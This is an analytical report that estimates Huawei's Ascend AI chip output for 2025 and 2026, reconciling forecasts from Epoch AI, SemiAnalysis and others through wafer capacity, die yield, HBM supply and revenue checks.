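SMIC appears able to make enough wafers. It would need 4,100 a month for the 950s and, if no TSMC dies were left, about 5,600 for the 430,000 910Cs, which still use the large die. The total of 9,700 a month is about half of Nikkei's figure. If the 950 die yields only 20 percent, which is one reading of TrendForce's estimate for N+3, the total rises to 13,400. SMIC could still supply that, but only a third of its advanced wafers would be left for phones and other customers.

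The schedule is tighter. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei sent out samples of the 950PR in January and expected full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. The target of 750,000 takes about 35,000 wafers, at 54 good dies per wafer. If SMIC began volume production in January and needed Epoch's figure of five months to turn a wafer into a chip, it could start 5,000 wafers a month for seven months. If it needed eight months, as JP Morgan estimates, only wafers started from January to April would be finished by the end of the year, and SMIC would have to start 8,700 a month from the outset on a new process. Some of the 750,000 could easily slip into 2027.

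The 950PR is the chip most exposed to a shortage of logic dies, because it needs two of them and no HBM. For every 1,000 wafers that SMIC falls short, Huawei would finish about 21,600 fewer 950s. The 950PR and 950DT use the same die, so Huawei would probably maintain production of the 950DT, which sells for three times as much, and make fewer 950PRs. During such a shortage, smuggling more HBM would change the mix of the two versions but not increase the total number of 950s.

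### What 1.5 million chips are worth

Epoch AI converts the total into 880,000 H100-equivalents. It divides the 950's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, about 1,000 trillion operations a second, by the H100's 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as about half an H100. The 910C doesn't support that format, so Epoch compares it with the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. The published total implies that each 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

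| Part of the estimate | Units | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 43% |
| 910C | 430,000 | 339,000 | 39% |
| 950DT with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 14% |
| 950DT with smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |

The 950 uses smaller dies, so a wafer gives more than three times as many 950s as 910Cs, but only about twice as much computing power, measured in H100-equivalents.

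By the same measure, Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents from 5.9 million chips in 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at less than 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the extremes of its confidence intervals. The comparison uses specifications on paper, and Epoch thinks Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider. But the 950DT does better on work limited by memory speed, because its memory bandwidth is comparable to an H100's.

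At the rate used for Grunewald's forecast, 880,000 H100-equivalents are about 229,000 B300-equivalents, which is above the top of his 90 percent interval for Ascends made in China. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 950PR and the foreign memory that he left out. If every 950DT with Chinese HBM were delayed until 2027, Epoch's total for 2026 would still be 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Losing the 910Cs would reduce Huawei's computing power by almost three times as much as that delay, and their number depends on how much of a stockpile from 2024 Huawei still had.

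## Outside evidence: teardowns, revenue and installed computing power

To prove any of these estimates wrong, an outsider needs evidence that doesn't start from wafers or memory stacks, and some is available. TechInsights has taken Huawei's chips apart, the *Financial Times* has reported how much Huawei earns from them, and ChinaTalk has tried to add up all of China's AI computing power.

### Inside the 910C

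On 25 August, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses. By October it had found TSMC dies in several samples, along with HBM2E from Samsung and SK Hynix. Press reports don't give the number of samples, but there were at least two, because Bloomberg's *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件* (2025) reports that the Samsung and SK Hynix memory came from different samples.

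A sample this small says little about SMIC's share of 910C production. If SMIC made the dies for a share s of all 910Cs, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all contain TSMC dies is

(1 − s)ⁿ

If SMIC's share were one half, the chance of finding TSMC dies in both of two opened chips would be 25 percent. That chance falls below 5 percent only if SMIC's share is above about 78 percent, so two chips would be strong evidence only against shares that high. To rule out a share above 20 percent with the same confidence, TechInsights would have to open 14 chips and find TSMC dies in all of them.

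The samples were also early. If a chip takes eight months to make, as JP Morgan estimates, any SMIC dies in a 910C that reached Canada by August 2025 came from wafers started in 2024, when SMIC was only beginning to make more Ascend dies. TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies appeared to match one that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. The teardown therefore confirms that Huawei was using its stockpile of TSMC dies, but it can't show who made the dies in chips finished later in 2025.

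Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* went further than the evidence. It described the teardown as covering a single chip, but implied that all 653,000 of the 910Cs SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 would use TSMC dies.

The memory found in the teardowns is slightly more informative. By SemiAnalysis's count, Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million foreign stacks, or 88 percent. If TechInsights opened only two chips and found Samsung memory in one and SK Hynix memory in the other, the chance of that result under SemiAnalysis's count was about 22 percent. That chance is too high to count against SemiAnalysis's total, but SK Hynix's share may be larger than the count suggests. SK Hynix said it had stopped all dealings with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it had no business relationships with the restricted companies. Neither statement rules out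 sales through intermediaries.

Nobody appears to have published a teardown of the Ascend 950. TechInsights based its doubts about data-centre chips on a phone processor, the Kirin 9030. SemiAnalysis has opened a teardown laboratory, but Tom's Hardware reports that the lab's first subject was the same phone chip. Opening a single 950PR would settle what type of memory it uses and how large its dies are. The number of chips per wafer varies by a factor of three depending on the die size assumed.

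People familiar with the chip said that the 950PR uses traditional DDR memory, according to Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). This supports Epoch AI's inference from the purported photograph. But the same people also described a premium version with HBM, so some of the 750,000 planned chips could still need the same scarce memory as the 950DT.

### Dividing revenue by chips

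Huawei's AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025 and should reach about $12 billion in 2026, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), which relays the *Financial Times*. The newspaper cited unnamed sources, and the 2026 figure reflected orders Huawei had received by the spring. Huawei's audited accounts put its total revenue for 2025 at $127.6 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*. AI chips would be only about 6 percent of that total, so the accounts are little help in checking the 2025 figure.

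Each estimate of output implies an average revenue per chip:

| Year | Estimate | Chips | Revenue per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Commerce Department | 200,000 | $37,500 |
| 2025 | CFR, median case | 400,000 | $18,750 |
| 2025 | Bernstein | 700,000 | $10,700 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | $9,300 |
| 2026 | SemiAnalysis, top of range | 300,000 | $40,000 |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | $8,000 |
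| 2026 | White House, taking "a few million" as 3 million | 3 million | $4,000 |

The best prices to compare these with come from people who spoke to Reuters in September 2026. Those prices are per card, and a card includes some components besides the chip. The dollar figures use exchange rates of about 6.9 yuan to the dollar for the start of the year and 6.7 for September.

| Card | Start of 2026 | September 2026 |
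|---|---|---|
| 910C | About 90,000 yuan ($13,000) | Over 110,000 yuan ($16,400) |
| 950PR | About 60,000 yuan ($8,700) | Over 80,000 yuan ($11,900) |
| 950DT | Not yet on sale | Over 250,000 yuan ($37,000) |

Even these prices are rough. In March, Reuters reported a planned price of 50,000 yuan for the 950PR, a sixth below the figure its sources recalled in September. There seems to be no reliable public price for the 910B, but it has half the silicon and memory of a 910C, so half the price, $6,500, is a reasonable guess.

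At $13,000 each, 200,000 910Cs would bring in $2.6 billion, about a third of the reported revenue. Huawei also sells whole systems, which cost more per chip. For Nvidia's H100, Epoch AI cites a breakdown in which a complete server sold for about 38 percent more than its eight processors. With the same premium, 200,000 chips would still bring in only $3.6 billion. If the newspaper's figure is roughly right, Huawei sold far more than 200,000 Ascends in 2025. This doesn't rule out the narrower reading of Kessler's figure, in which it counts only chips with Chinese-made dies, because the revenue includes sales of chips with dies from TSMC.

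By contrast, the 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs that SemiAnalysis forecast would be worth about $9.5 billion at these prices, $2 billion more than Huawei reportedly earned. Internal use could explain much of the difference. Huawei reportedly kept about 100,000 910Cs for itself, which would be worth $1.3 billion. If those chips earned no sales revenue, an average discount of 8 percent on the rest would account for the remainder.

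Discounts of that size are common for large buyers. Cambricon's Siyuan 590 had a reported market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan in 2025, but the company's average revenue per chip was slightly below that range. Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon earned only 46,560 yuan per chip in 2024, when a single customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79 percent of its revenue and could bargain for a low price.

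Some chips may also have been made in 2025 and sold in 2026, so they would count towards production in the first year and revenue in the second. Reuters reported that Huawei had trouble persuading big private technology companies to buy the 910C in large numbers, and TechNode (2025) reported that ByteDance bought almost no Ascends in 2025.

The revenue figure also fits a much lower count. If Huawei sold every chip in a complete server at a 38 percent premium, only $5.4 billion of the $7.5 billion would be for the chips themselves, enough for about 420,000 910Cs. Revenue therefore rules out the Commerce Department's figure as a total, but it is consistent with both CFR's median case and a forecast twice as high.

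### The money expected in 2026

Epoch AI's $8,000 per chip looks close to the price of a 950PR, but half of Epoch's chips are more expensive models. At prices from the start of the year, Epoch's 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in $12.1 billion. That already exceeds the $12 billion that $8,000 per chip implies for all 1.5 million chips, including 320,000 950DTs. The 950DTs would add $6.4 billion at Epoch's guess of $20,000 each, or almost $12 billion at the September price.

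The total of at least $18.5 billion is hard to reconcile with the expected size of the market. Morgan Stanley expects all Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). That would leave at most $2.5 billion for all of Huawei's Chinese rivals. The *Financial Times* figure came before most of the price rises and the launch of the 950DT, so actual revenue could well exceed $12 billion. But the numbers are easiest to reconcile if most of the 950DTs reach customers in 2027, which would also fit the reports of CXMT's slow progress with HBM.

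Orders for the 950PR agree better with Epoch's forecast. The chip accounted for most of Huawei's orders in 2026, according to Reuters. If that means most of their value, orders for the 950PR come to at least $6 billion, or about 690,000 cards at $8,700 each. The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed bulk orders for hundreds of thousands of cards. Orders measure demand, however, and can easily exceed what Huawei makes. According to TechNode, ByteDance alone was planning to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Ascends in 2026, enough to buy about 670,000 950PRs, or nearly 90 percent of Huawei's target.

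The White House figure of "a few million" 910Cs fails this test, as it failed the memory test. Two million chips would cost $26 billion at the January price, more than Morgan Stanley expects the whole Chinese industry to earn. SemiAnalysis's 300,000 chips would have to sell for about three times the price of a 910C, which confirms that its forecast can't be used as Huawei's total now that the 950PR exists.

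Companies that later published their numbers give an idea of how much error to expect from a revenue test. Although Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, Epoch AI estimated 15 percent fewer Blackwell chips than Nvidia's chief executive announced. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch relied mainly on evidence from data centres and first estimated 2.5 million chips, but Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. Outsiders have worse information about Huawei than about either company.

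### Two routes to 2.8 million

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates of all the computing power available to Chinese companies. Aqib Zakaria counted chips, and Nick Corvino worked backwards from what the chips were doing. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and according to ChinaTalk, they didn't compare numbers until they had finished.

Zakaria's count has four parts:

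| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Domestic chips make up 32 percent of Zakaria's total, and Huawei's alone make up 25 percent, so the total is a very weak test of Huawei's output. With no Ascend chips, the total would be 2.1 million, and with twice as many it would be 3.5 million. Both figures are within Zakaria's range and Corvino's range of 1.9 to 5.6 million.

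Errors elsewhere in the count could hide a large error in the Huawei estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That differs from Zakaria's figure by about as much as China's other chip designers contribute in total. The amount of remote use is even more uncertain.

Corvino started from the work that Chinese AI systems do, estimating that answering users, ranking videos, surveillance and similar tasks would keep 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55 percent of the time by his estimate, so this work needs 431,000 of them. For training, he took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised this by half for likely under-reporting, and scaled it up to the whole country. This gave 298 million hours a year, enough to occupy 128,000 dedicated chips. The two add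 up to about 558,000 chips, which Corvino called the minimum. He then assumed that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and divided the minimum by that share to get 2.8 million chips.

The last step multiplies everything before it by five, and ChinaTalk bases this step on conversations and other people's estimates. Corvino also allowed for some of the idleness twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The number working at an average moment would be about 271,000, with 237,000 serving users and 34,000 used for training. Dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million, which is half the published total and below the bottom of both ranges. Corvino may have meant the 20 percent as the share of purchased chips that are in service, but he defined it as the share doing anything at all.

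A reader of the first article pointed to a possible third check, a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million Zakaria counted inside China. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only about 800,000. An official count could be independent of the foreign analysts, but a national total wouldn't show how much of the computing power came from Huawei.

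### Who relies on whom

Zakaria used figures of 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs for Huawei's output rather than estimating it himself. These are exactly the totals for 2024 and 2025 in *Data on AI Chip Sales*, which You, Somala and Edelman (2025) compiled for Epoch AI.

In that dataset, Epoch AI starts from revenue for Nvidia and AMD, but for Huawei it combines other people's estimates, again without modelling the factories. For 910Bs in 2024, the Chinese news site 36kr reported about 400,000, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein estimated 450,000, and the *Financial Times* gave 200,000; Epoch chose 400,000. Only SemiAnalysis had a figure for 910Cs that year, 50,000, and Epoch used it. Epoch's 2025 figures, 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs, also stayed close to SemiAnalysis's.

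Most of the other public estimates lead back to the same few places:

| Estimate | What it takes from others |
|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, total computing power | Epoch AI's Ascend numbers |
| Epoch AI, sales in 2024 and 2025 | Mainly SemiAnalysis, with 36kr, Bernstein and press reports |
| Epoch AI, forecast for 2026 | SemiAnalysis's memory stockpile and CXMT wafers; Huawei's reported 950PR target |
| Grunewald, 2026 | SemiAnalysis's SMIC capacity and one of two memory forecasts |
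| IFP, range for 2026 | SemiAnalysis at the bottom, Bloomberg's sources at the top |

Reuters reported the target of 750,000 950PR chips in March, citing two unnamed people, so half of Epoch's chip count for 2026 may depend on their account.

Agreement among these estimates is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be. Averaging three estimates with independent errors of about 30 percent would typically reduce the error to about 17 percent, but if all three analysts had copied one such estimate, the average would still be off by about 30 percent.

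IDC's count of 812,000 Huawei chips in 2025 is the best candidate for independent confirmation, since IDC tracks shipments. Its figure for Cambricon, reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, nearly matches the company's reported sales. But those sales include some small chips for devices outside data centres, so IDC may have relied on Cambricon's own total. Huawei does not publish a comparable total.

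IDC also seems to count more kinds of chip than the other sources. It found that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in 2025 and AMD about 160,000, according to Khaleej Times. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's data, estimates that only about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s reached China between early 2024 and April 2025, along with 32,500 of AMD's equivalent chip in total. Either Epoch's data omit many imports or IDC includes weaker cards. If IDC also included weaker cards for Huawei, its Huawei count of 812,000 includes some chips smaller than the 910B, and that count's close match with SemiAnalysis's 805,000 is partly a coincidence.

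## The estimates compared on one calculation

Agreement between forecasters is weak evidence when they share sources, and differences between their estimates can be misleading if they are counting different things. The table below groups the main estimates by the year they cover. A dash marks an input that the forecaster did not disclose.

| Estimate | Year | Unit | Wafers a month | Share for AI | Die size, mm² | Die yield | Foreign dies | HBM stacks | Packaging yield | Result |
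|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, March 2025 | 2025 | 910Cs | 20,000, rising to 50,000 | – | 666 | 20% | Over 2 million | About a year's supply | 75% | 1 million from TSMC dies, before packaging losses |
| Mizuho, May 2025 | 2025 | Ascend units | – | – | – | About 30% | – | – | – | Over 700,000 |
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | Capacity | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | At most 200,000 |
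| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | Chips shipped | 45,000 by December | – | – | – | 2.9 million | 13 million | – | 805,000 |
| JP Morgan, about September 2025 | 2025 | Dies | – | – | 700 | – | Left out | – | – | 600,000–650,000 |
| Bernstein, 2025 | 2025 | Chips | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 700,000 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 2025 | AI wafers | 7,000, for AI only | – | 78 dies per wafer | 30% | – | – | – | About 2 million good dies |
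| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2026 | 910Cs | 60,000 | – | – | – | Used up by mid-year | 2 million, Chinese | No losses subtracted | 250,000–300,000 |
| JP Morgan, about September 2025 | 2026 | Dies | – | – | 700 | – | Left out | – | – | 800,000–850,000 |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | 2026 | Dies | – | – | – | Included, not stated | Included, not stated | – | – | Up to 1.6 million |
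| IFP, October 2025 | 2026 | B300-equivalents | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 62,000–160,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 2026 | Chips | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 million; high case 2 million |
| White House, December 2025 | 2026 | 910C capacity | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | "A few million" |
| Grunewald, early 2026 | 2026 | B300-equivalents | 60,000 | 37.5% | 666 | 46.7% | Counted separately | 2 or 7 million | 70% | 40,000, or about 200,000 910Cs |
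| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | Chips | – | – | 665 and 400 | – | – | 2.8 million left over, plus Chinese and smuggled | 80% | 1.5 million |

Only Grunewald filled every column. CSIS filled nearly all of them, but it measured Huawei's memory in months of production and gave no allocation apart from a hypothetical 100 percent. The two US government figures, the lowest for 2025 and the highest for 2026, come without inputs. IFP gives none either, because it converted other forecasts.

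The share of wafers that goes to AI chips has the most blanks of any important column. Grunewald is the only forecaster who states a share for the year he covers, and his figure is an assumption.

### Changing one input at a time

The baseline below is an illustration for 2026, not a forecast. It assumes that SMIC processes 60,000 advanced wafers a month, as Patel and colleagues expected, and uses 20 percent of them, or 12,000, for Ascend chips. That is about halfway between Morgan Stanley's figures of 7,000 AI wafers a month in 2025 and 18,000 by 2027. Each wafer holds 80 dies of 665 mm², and 30 percent of them work, the yield Mizuho and Morgan Stanley used. The baseline also assumes that Huawei makes only 910Cs, has 2 million Chinese HBM stacks and no foreign parts, and loses a quarter of its chips in packaging.

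With these inputs, SMIC makes 3.46 million good dies in a year, enough for 1.73 million 910Cs. There is only enough memory for 250,000 910Cs, which leaves six out of every seven good dies without memory. Packaging losses then reduce the 250,000 to 187,500.

| Input changed | Range | Good dies | Factor | Finished 910Cs | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die yield | 20% to 65% | 2.3 to 7.5 million | 3.3 | 187,500 | 1 |
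| Capacity, wafers a month | 45,000 to 80,000 | 2.6 to 4.6 million | 1.8 | 187,500 | 1 |
| Allocation | 5% to 50% | 0.86 to 8.6 million | 10 | 187,500 | 1 |
| Die size | 665 to 400 mm² | 3.5 to 10 million | 2.9 | 187,500 | 1 |
| HBM supply | 2 to 7 million stacks | 3.5 million | 1 | 187,500 to 656,000 | 3.5 |
| Packaging yield | 70% to 100% | 3.5 million | 1 | 175,000 to 250,000 | 1.4 |

The row for die size keeps SMIC's defect density constant, so the yield rises from 30 to 48 percent as the die shrinks. It also keeps eight HBM stacks per chip to isolate the effect of the silicon.

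Changing any one of the four logic inputs alone does not change the number of finished chips, and changing three of them together changes it only slightly. With a yield of 20 percent, 45,000 wafers a month and an allocation of 5 percent, SMIC makes 432,000 good dies. With a yield of 65 percent, 80,000 wafers a month and an allocation of 50 percent, it makes 25 million, or 58 times as many. Huawei finishes 162,000 chips in the first case and 187,500 in the second, or 16 percent more.

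Treating a die forecast as a chip forecast can therefore lead to a large error. 3DTested used SemiAnalysis's figure of over 5 million dies for the last quarter of 2026 to give a figure of 2.25 million 910C processors. Those processors would need 18 million HBM stacks, nine times what SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make in the whole year.

Without the memory limit, the baseline gives 1.3 million finished 910Cs, and raising the allocation to 50 percent gives 3.2 million, which would match the White House's "a few million".

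The baseline uses 60,000 SMIC wafers for every month, or 720,000 for the year. Allowing for SMIC's growth and an eight-month production time lowers the total to 483,000. This reduces the number of good dies by a third but doesn't change the number of finished chips. A similar timing correction to CXMT's memory wafers directly reduces the number of finished chips.

### When dies would run out first

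The 910C uses four HBM stacks for each logic die, so 2 million stacks are enough for 500,000 good dies. If SMIC makes fewer good dies than that, dies limit output instead of memory. The table shows the allocation at which dies become the limit, for two levels of capacity and two of memory. The lower capacity level is the maximum that Nikkei reported for all of China in February 2026.

| Wafers a month | HBM stacks | 20% yield | 30% yield | 40% yield | 65% yield |
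|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 2 million | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 60,000 | 7 million | 15% | 10% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| 20,000 | 2 million | 13% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 4.0% |
| 20,000 | 7 million | 46% | 30% | 23% | 14% |

At the baseline allocation of 20 percent, SMIC would become the bottleneck only if the die yield fell below 4.3 percent. With Nikkei's capacity the threshold is 13 percent, which is still below every reported yield for the 910B die except the 5 percent that IFP used in one of its averages. The eight-month delay would raise all the thresholds for 60,000 wafers by about half, which changes little at 2 million stacks.

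The answer is much less certain if CXMT makes 7 million stacks. SMIC would then need to give Ascend between 10 and 30 percent of its wafers at a 30 percent yield, and nobody outside SMIC knows whether it does. SMIC's numbers therefore matter under Grunewald's higher memory forecast but barely affect the answer under the lower one.

In the baseline, 13.8 million stacks of HBM would match the supply of dies. At the yields SemiAnalysis estimated in June 2026, CXMT could make that many from about 65,000 wafers a month, or about a quarter of its capacity. This is consistent with Patel and colleagues' remark that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of CXMT's wafers. But CXMT lacked the tools to convert that many production lines to HBM in 2025. The forecast that Epoch AI uses has CXMT reaching 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month at the end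 of 2028, so memory could limit Huawei until some time in 2028 even if SMIC stopped expanding.

The newer chips change the result slightly. A 950DT pairs two stacks with each die instead of four, so the same memory is enough for twice as many dies. But the dies are smaller, and a wafer gives almost three times as many good ones. At 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC could make enough dies for 2 million stacks with 2 percent of its wafers, compared with 2.9 percent for the 910C.

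These thresholds don't apply to the 950PR, which probably uses no HBM.

### 200,000 and 805,000 for 2025

Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 chips, 605,000 more than the Commerce Department's maximum of 200,000. Part of the gap comes from the mix of models. ChinaTalk's figures imply that a 910B is worth about 0.34 of an H100 and a 910C about 0.77. If Commerce meant 910Cs, its maximum is equivalent to 154,000 H100s, compared with 552,000 for the forecast. The forecast is then 3.6 times Commerce's maximum in computing power, compared with about four times in number of chips.

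The difference between capacity and shipments does not account for the gap between the two figures. A company can normally make at least as many chips as it ships, so a capacity of 200,000 makes shipments of 805,000 harder to explain, unless many of the shipped chips were finished in 2024.

Foreign dies could account for far more. If Kessler meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, a reading the Commerce Department has never confirmed, the other 605,000 chips must contain dies from TSMC. The table shows whether the stock of TSMC dies was large enough to make them, after subtracting the 680,000 dies Huawei needed for its 2024 chips, assuming TSMC supplied them all. It uses a packaging yield of 75 percent and Patel and colleagues' mix of 910Bs and 910Cs.

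| | All 2.9 million TSMC dies worked | 55% of them worked |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies left for 2025 | 2.2 million | 0.92 million |
| Chips they could supply | 920,000 | 380,000 |
| Chips needed to close the gap | 605,000 | 605,000 |
| Chips still unexplained | None | 225,000 |

Definitions can therefore explain between 63 and 100 percent of the gap. If Kessler also left out the 910B, and Huawei used every remaining TSMC die in 910Cs, the unexplained part in the second column falls to about 110,000 chips. If he meant every Ascend chip, foreign dies explain none of the gap.

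McGuire raised the possibility that SMIC had made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Even then, both figures could be correct, because 200,000 was only a maximum and the stock of TSMC dies alone could have supplied both years' shipments if 90 percent of them worked.

The narrow reading reconciles the two counts of finished chips, but the estimates of how many dies SMIC makes still differ widely. Two hundred thousand 910Cs need about 533,000 good dies, while Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make 2.5 million, nearly five times as many. Counting only wafers that had time to become chips in 2025 would remove about a third of the 2.5 million, and assuming a yield of 20 percent instead of 40 would halve the rest. A different allocation could explain the remaining factor of 1.5. Neither side has published its yield or allocation, so many other combinations could also explain the gap.

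If Huawei made only 200,000 910Cs in 2025, the low figure, it would have used about 2.1 million HBM stacks. Assuming it had received 80 percent of the foreign stock and used 2.7 million stacks in 2024, it would have entered 2026 with 5.6 million, enough for another 520,000 910Cs. If it instead made 805,000 chips in 2025, it would have had almost no stacks left. Someone who believes that Huawei's total output was very low in 2025 should therefore expect it to make more HBM-based chips in 2026, unless something other than memory was limiting production.

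### 300,000 and 1.5 million for 2026

The top of Patel and colleagues' range for 2026 differs from Epoch AI's median by 1.2 million chips, and Epoch AI's breakdown by memory source accounts for the entire difference.

| Part of the gap | Chips | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 950PRs, without HBM | +750,000 | 62.5% |
| 910Cs with leftover foreign HBM | +280,000 | 23% |
| 910Cs made possible by HBM smuggled in 2025 | +150,000 | 12.5% |
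| 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026 | +80,000 | 7% |
| Chips with Chinese HBM: 240,000 instead of 300,000 | −60,000 | −5% |
| Total | +1,200,000 | 100% |

The largest part of the difference comes mostly from timing. Patel and colleagues published their forecast on 8 September 2025. Ten days later, according to McGuire, Huawei published the roadmap that announced the 950PR, so the forecast could not have included that chip.

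The estimates differ on the 510,000 chips with foreign HBM because Patel and colleagues excluded both smuggling and leftover stock. If they were right to exclude the leftover stock, all 430,000 of the 910Cs would be removed from Epoch's total, reducing it to 1.07 million.

On chips with Chinese HBM the two forecasts look as if they agree, with 250,000 to 300,000 in one and 240,000 in the other. But Patel and colleagues were counting 910Cs, which need eight stacks each, and Epoch AI was counting 950DTs, which need four. Starting from the lower end of Patel and colleagues' range and changing one assumption at a time shows how the numbers end up so close:

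| Assumption | Chips with Chinese HBM |
|---|---|
| 2 million stacks, eight per chip, no losses | 250,000 |
| Four stacks per chip | 500,000 |
| 80% of packages survive | 400,000 |
| Huawei's supply is 85% of CXMT's output, including XMC's stacks | 340,000 |
| CXMT supplies 1.4 million stacks in time, instead of 2 million | 240,000 |

The first change doubles the number of chips, and the other three cancel that gain. Epoch AI's 240,000 chips use about 1.2 million stacks, including packaging losses, which is 40 percent less than Patel and colleagues' 2 million. Epoch is therefore more pessimistic about Chinese memory, although its total for Huawei is five times as high. The difference is smaller in gigabytes because Epoch assumes 24 GB per stack, or 29 million GB in all, while 2 million stacks of the 16 GB kind used in the 910C would hold 32 million.

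A shortfall in CXMT's memory output would cut Patel and colleagues' total by a much larger proportion than Epoch's. Such a shortfall is likely, because Downing found no Chinese company making HBM in volume by late November 2026. If Chinese memory output for the year were half what each forecast assumed, Patel and colleagues' range would fall to between 125,000 and 150,000 chips, while Epoch's total would fall by only 8 percent, to 1.38 million.

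Grunewald's median estimate for 2026, about 200,000 910Cs, counts only chips with Chinese HBM, as does Patel and colleagues' forecast. Huawei's plan for that year, as Gulf News reported it from Bloomberg, comes to between 525,000 and 700,000 finished chips, not far below the 750,000 that Epoch expects with HBM from all sources. Adding the 950PR doubles Epoch's total to 1.5 million. Most of the spread from 200,000 to 1.5 million therefore comes from how many kinds of memory each forecaster included.

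The estimates differ less in computing power than in number of chips. At the conversion rates Epoch uses, 300,000 910Cs are equivalent to about 237,000 H100s, and Epoch's own estimate of 1.5 million chips is equivalent to 880,000. Epoch's estimate is five times as high in chips but 3.7 times as high in computing power, because it includes 950s, which are each less powerful than a 910C.

### Which inputs matter most

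For 2025, the treatment of TSMC's dies matters most. With only the Chinese-made dies that JP Morgan forecast, Huawei could have finished about 235,000 910Cs instead of 805,000 Ascends. The choice between counting chips and counting dies matters second most, since those 805,000 chips contain nearly 1.5 million dies. Packaging yield is third because, although its full range could change the total by a factor of 1.4, the published figures of 75 and 80 percent are much closer together.

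If nearly all of the TSMC dies worked, SMIC's yield, allocation and capacity rank last among the causes of disagreement for 2025, because the stock of TSMC dies could cover almost any shortfall. If only 55 percent worked, SMIC had to supply the dies for about 425,000 of the 805,000 chips, and its output ranks second. Nearly all of the year's production depended on foreign HBM, but HBM causes little of the disagreement because most forecasters who give a number for it use the same figure of 13 million stacks.

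The estimates for 2026 differ most over whether they include chips without HBM, which make up 750,000 of Epoch AI's total. Leftover and smuggled HBM is second, accounting for another 510,000 chips. The supply of Chinese HBM and the number of stacks per chip are together third, and packaging yield is fourth. Chinese HBM would rank near the top if supply reached seven million stacks, enough for 656,000 910Cs or 1.3 million 950DTs, but CXMT's slow progress makes that very unlikely in 2026.

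The logic inputs matter least for every chip that uses HBM, but they limit output of the 950PR. At the baseline defect density, making 750,000 of these chips would take 4 percent of SMIC's wafers if it processes 60,000 a month, and 12 percent if it processes 20,000. If SMIC processed 20,000 wafers a month and gave the 950PR only 5 percent of them, Huawei could finish about 312,000 chips, less than half of its reported target.
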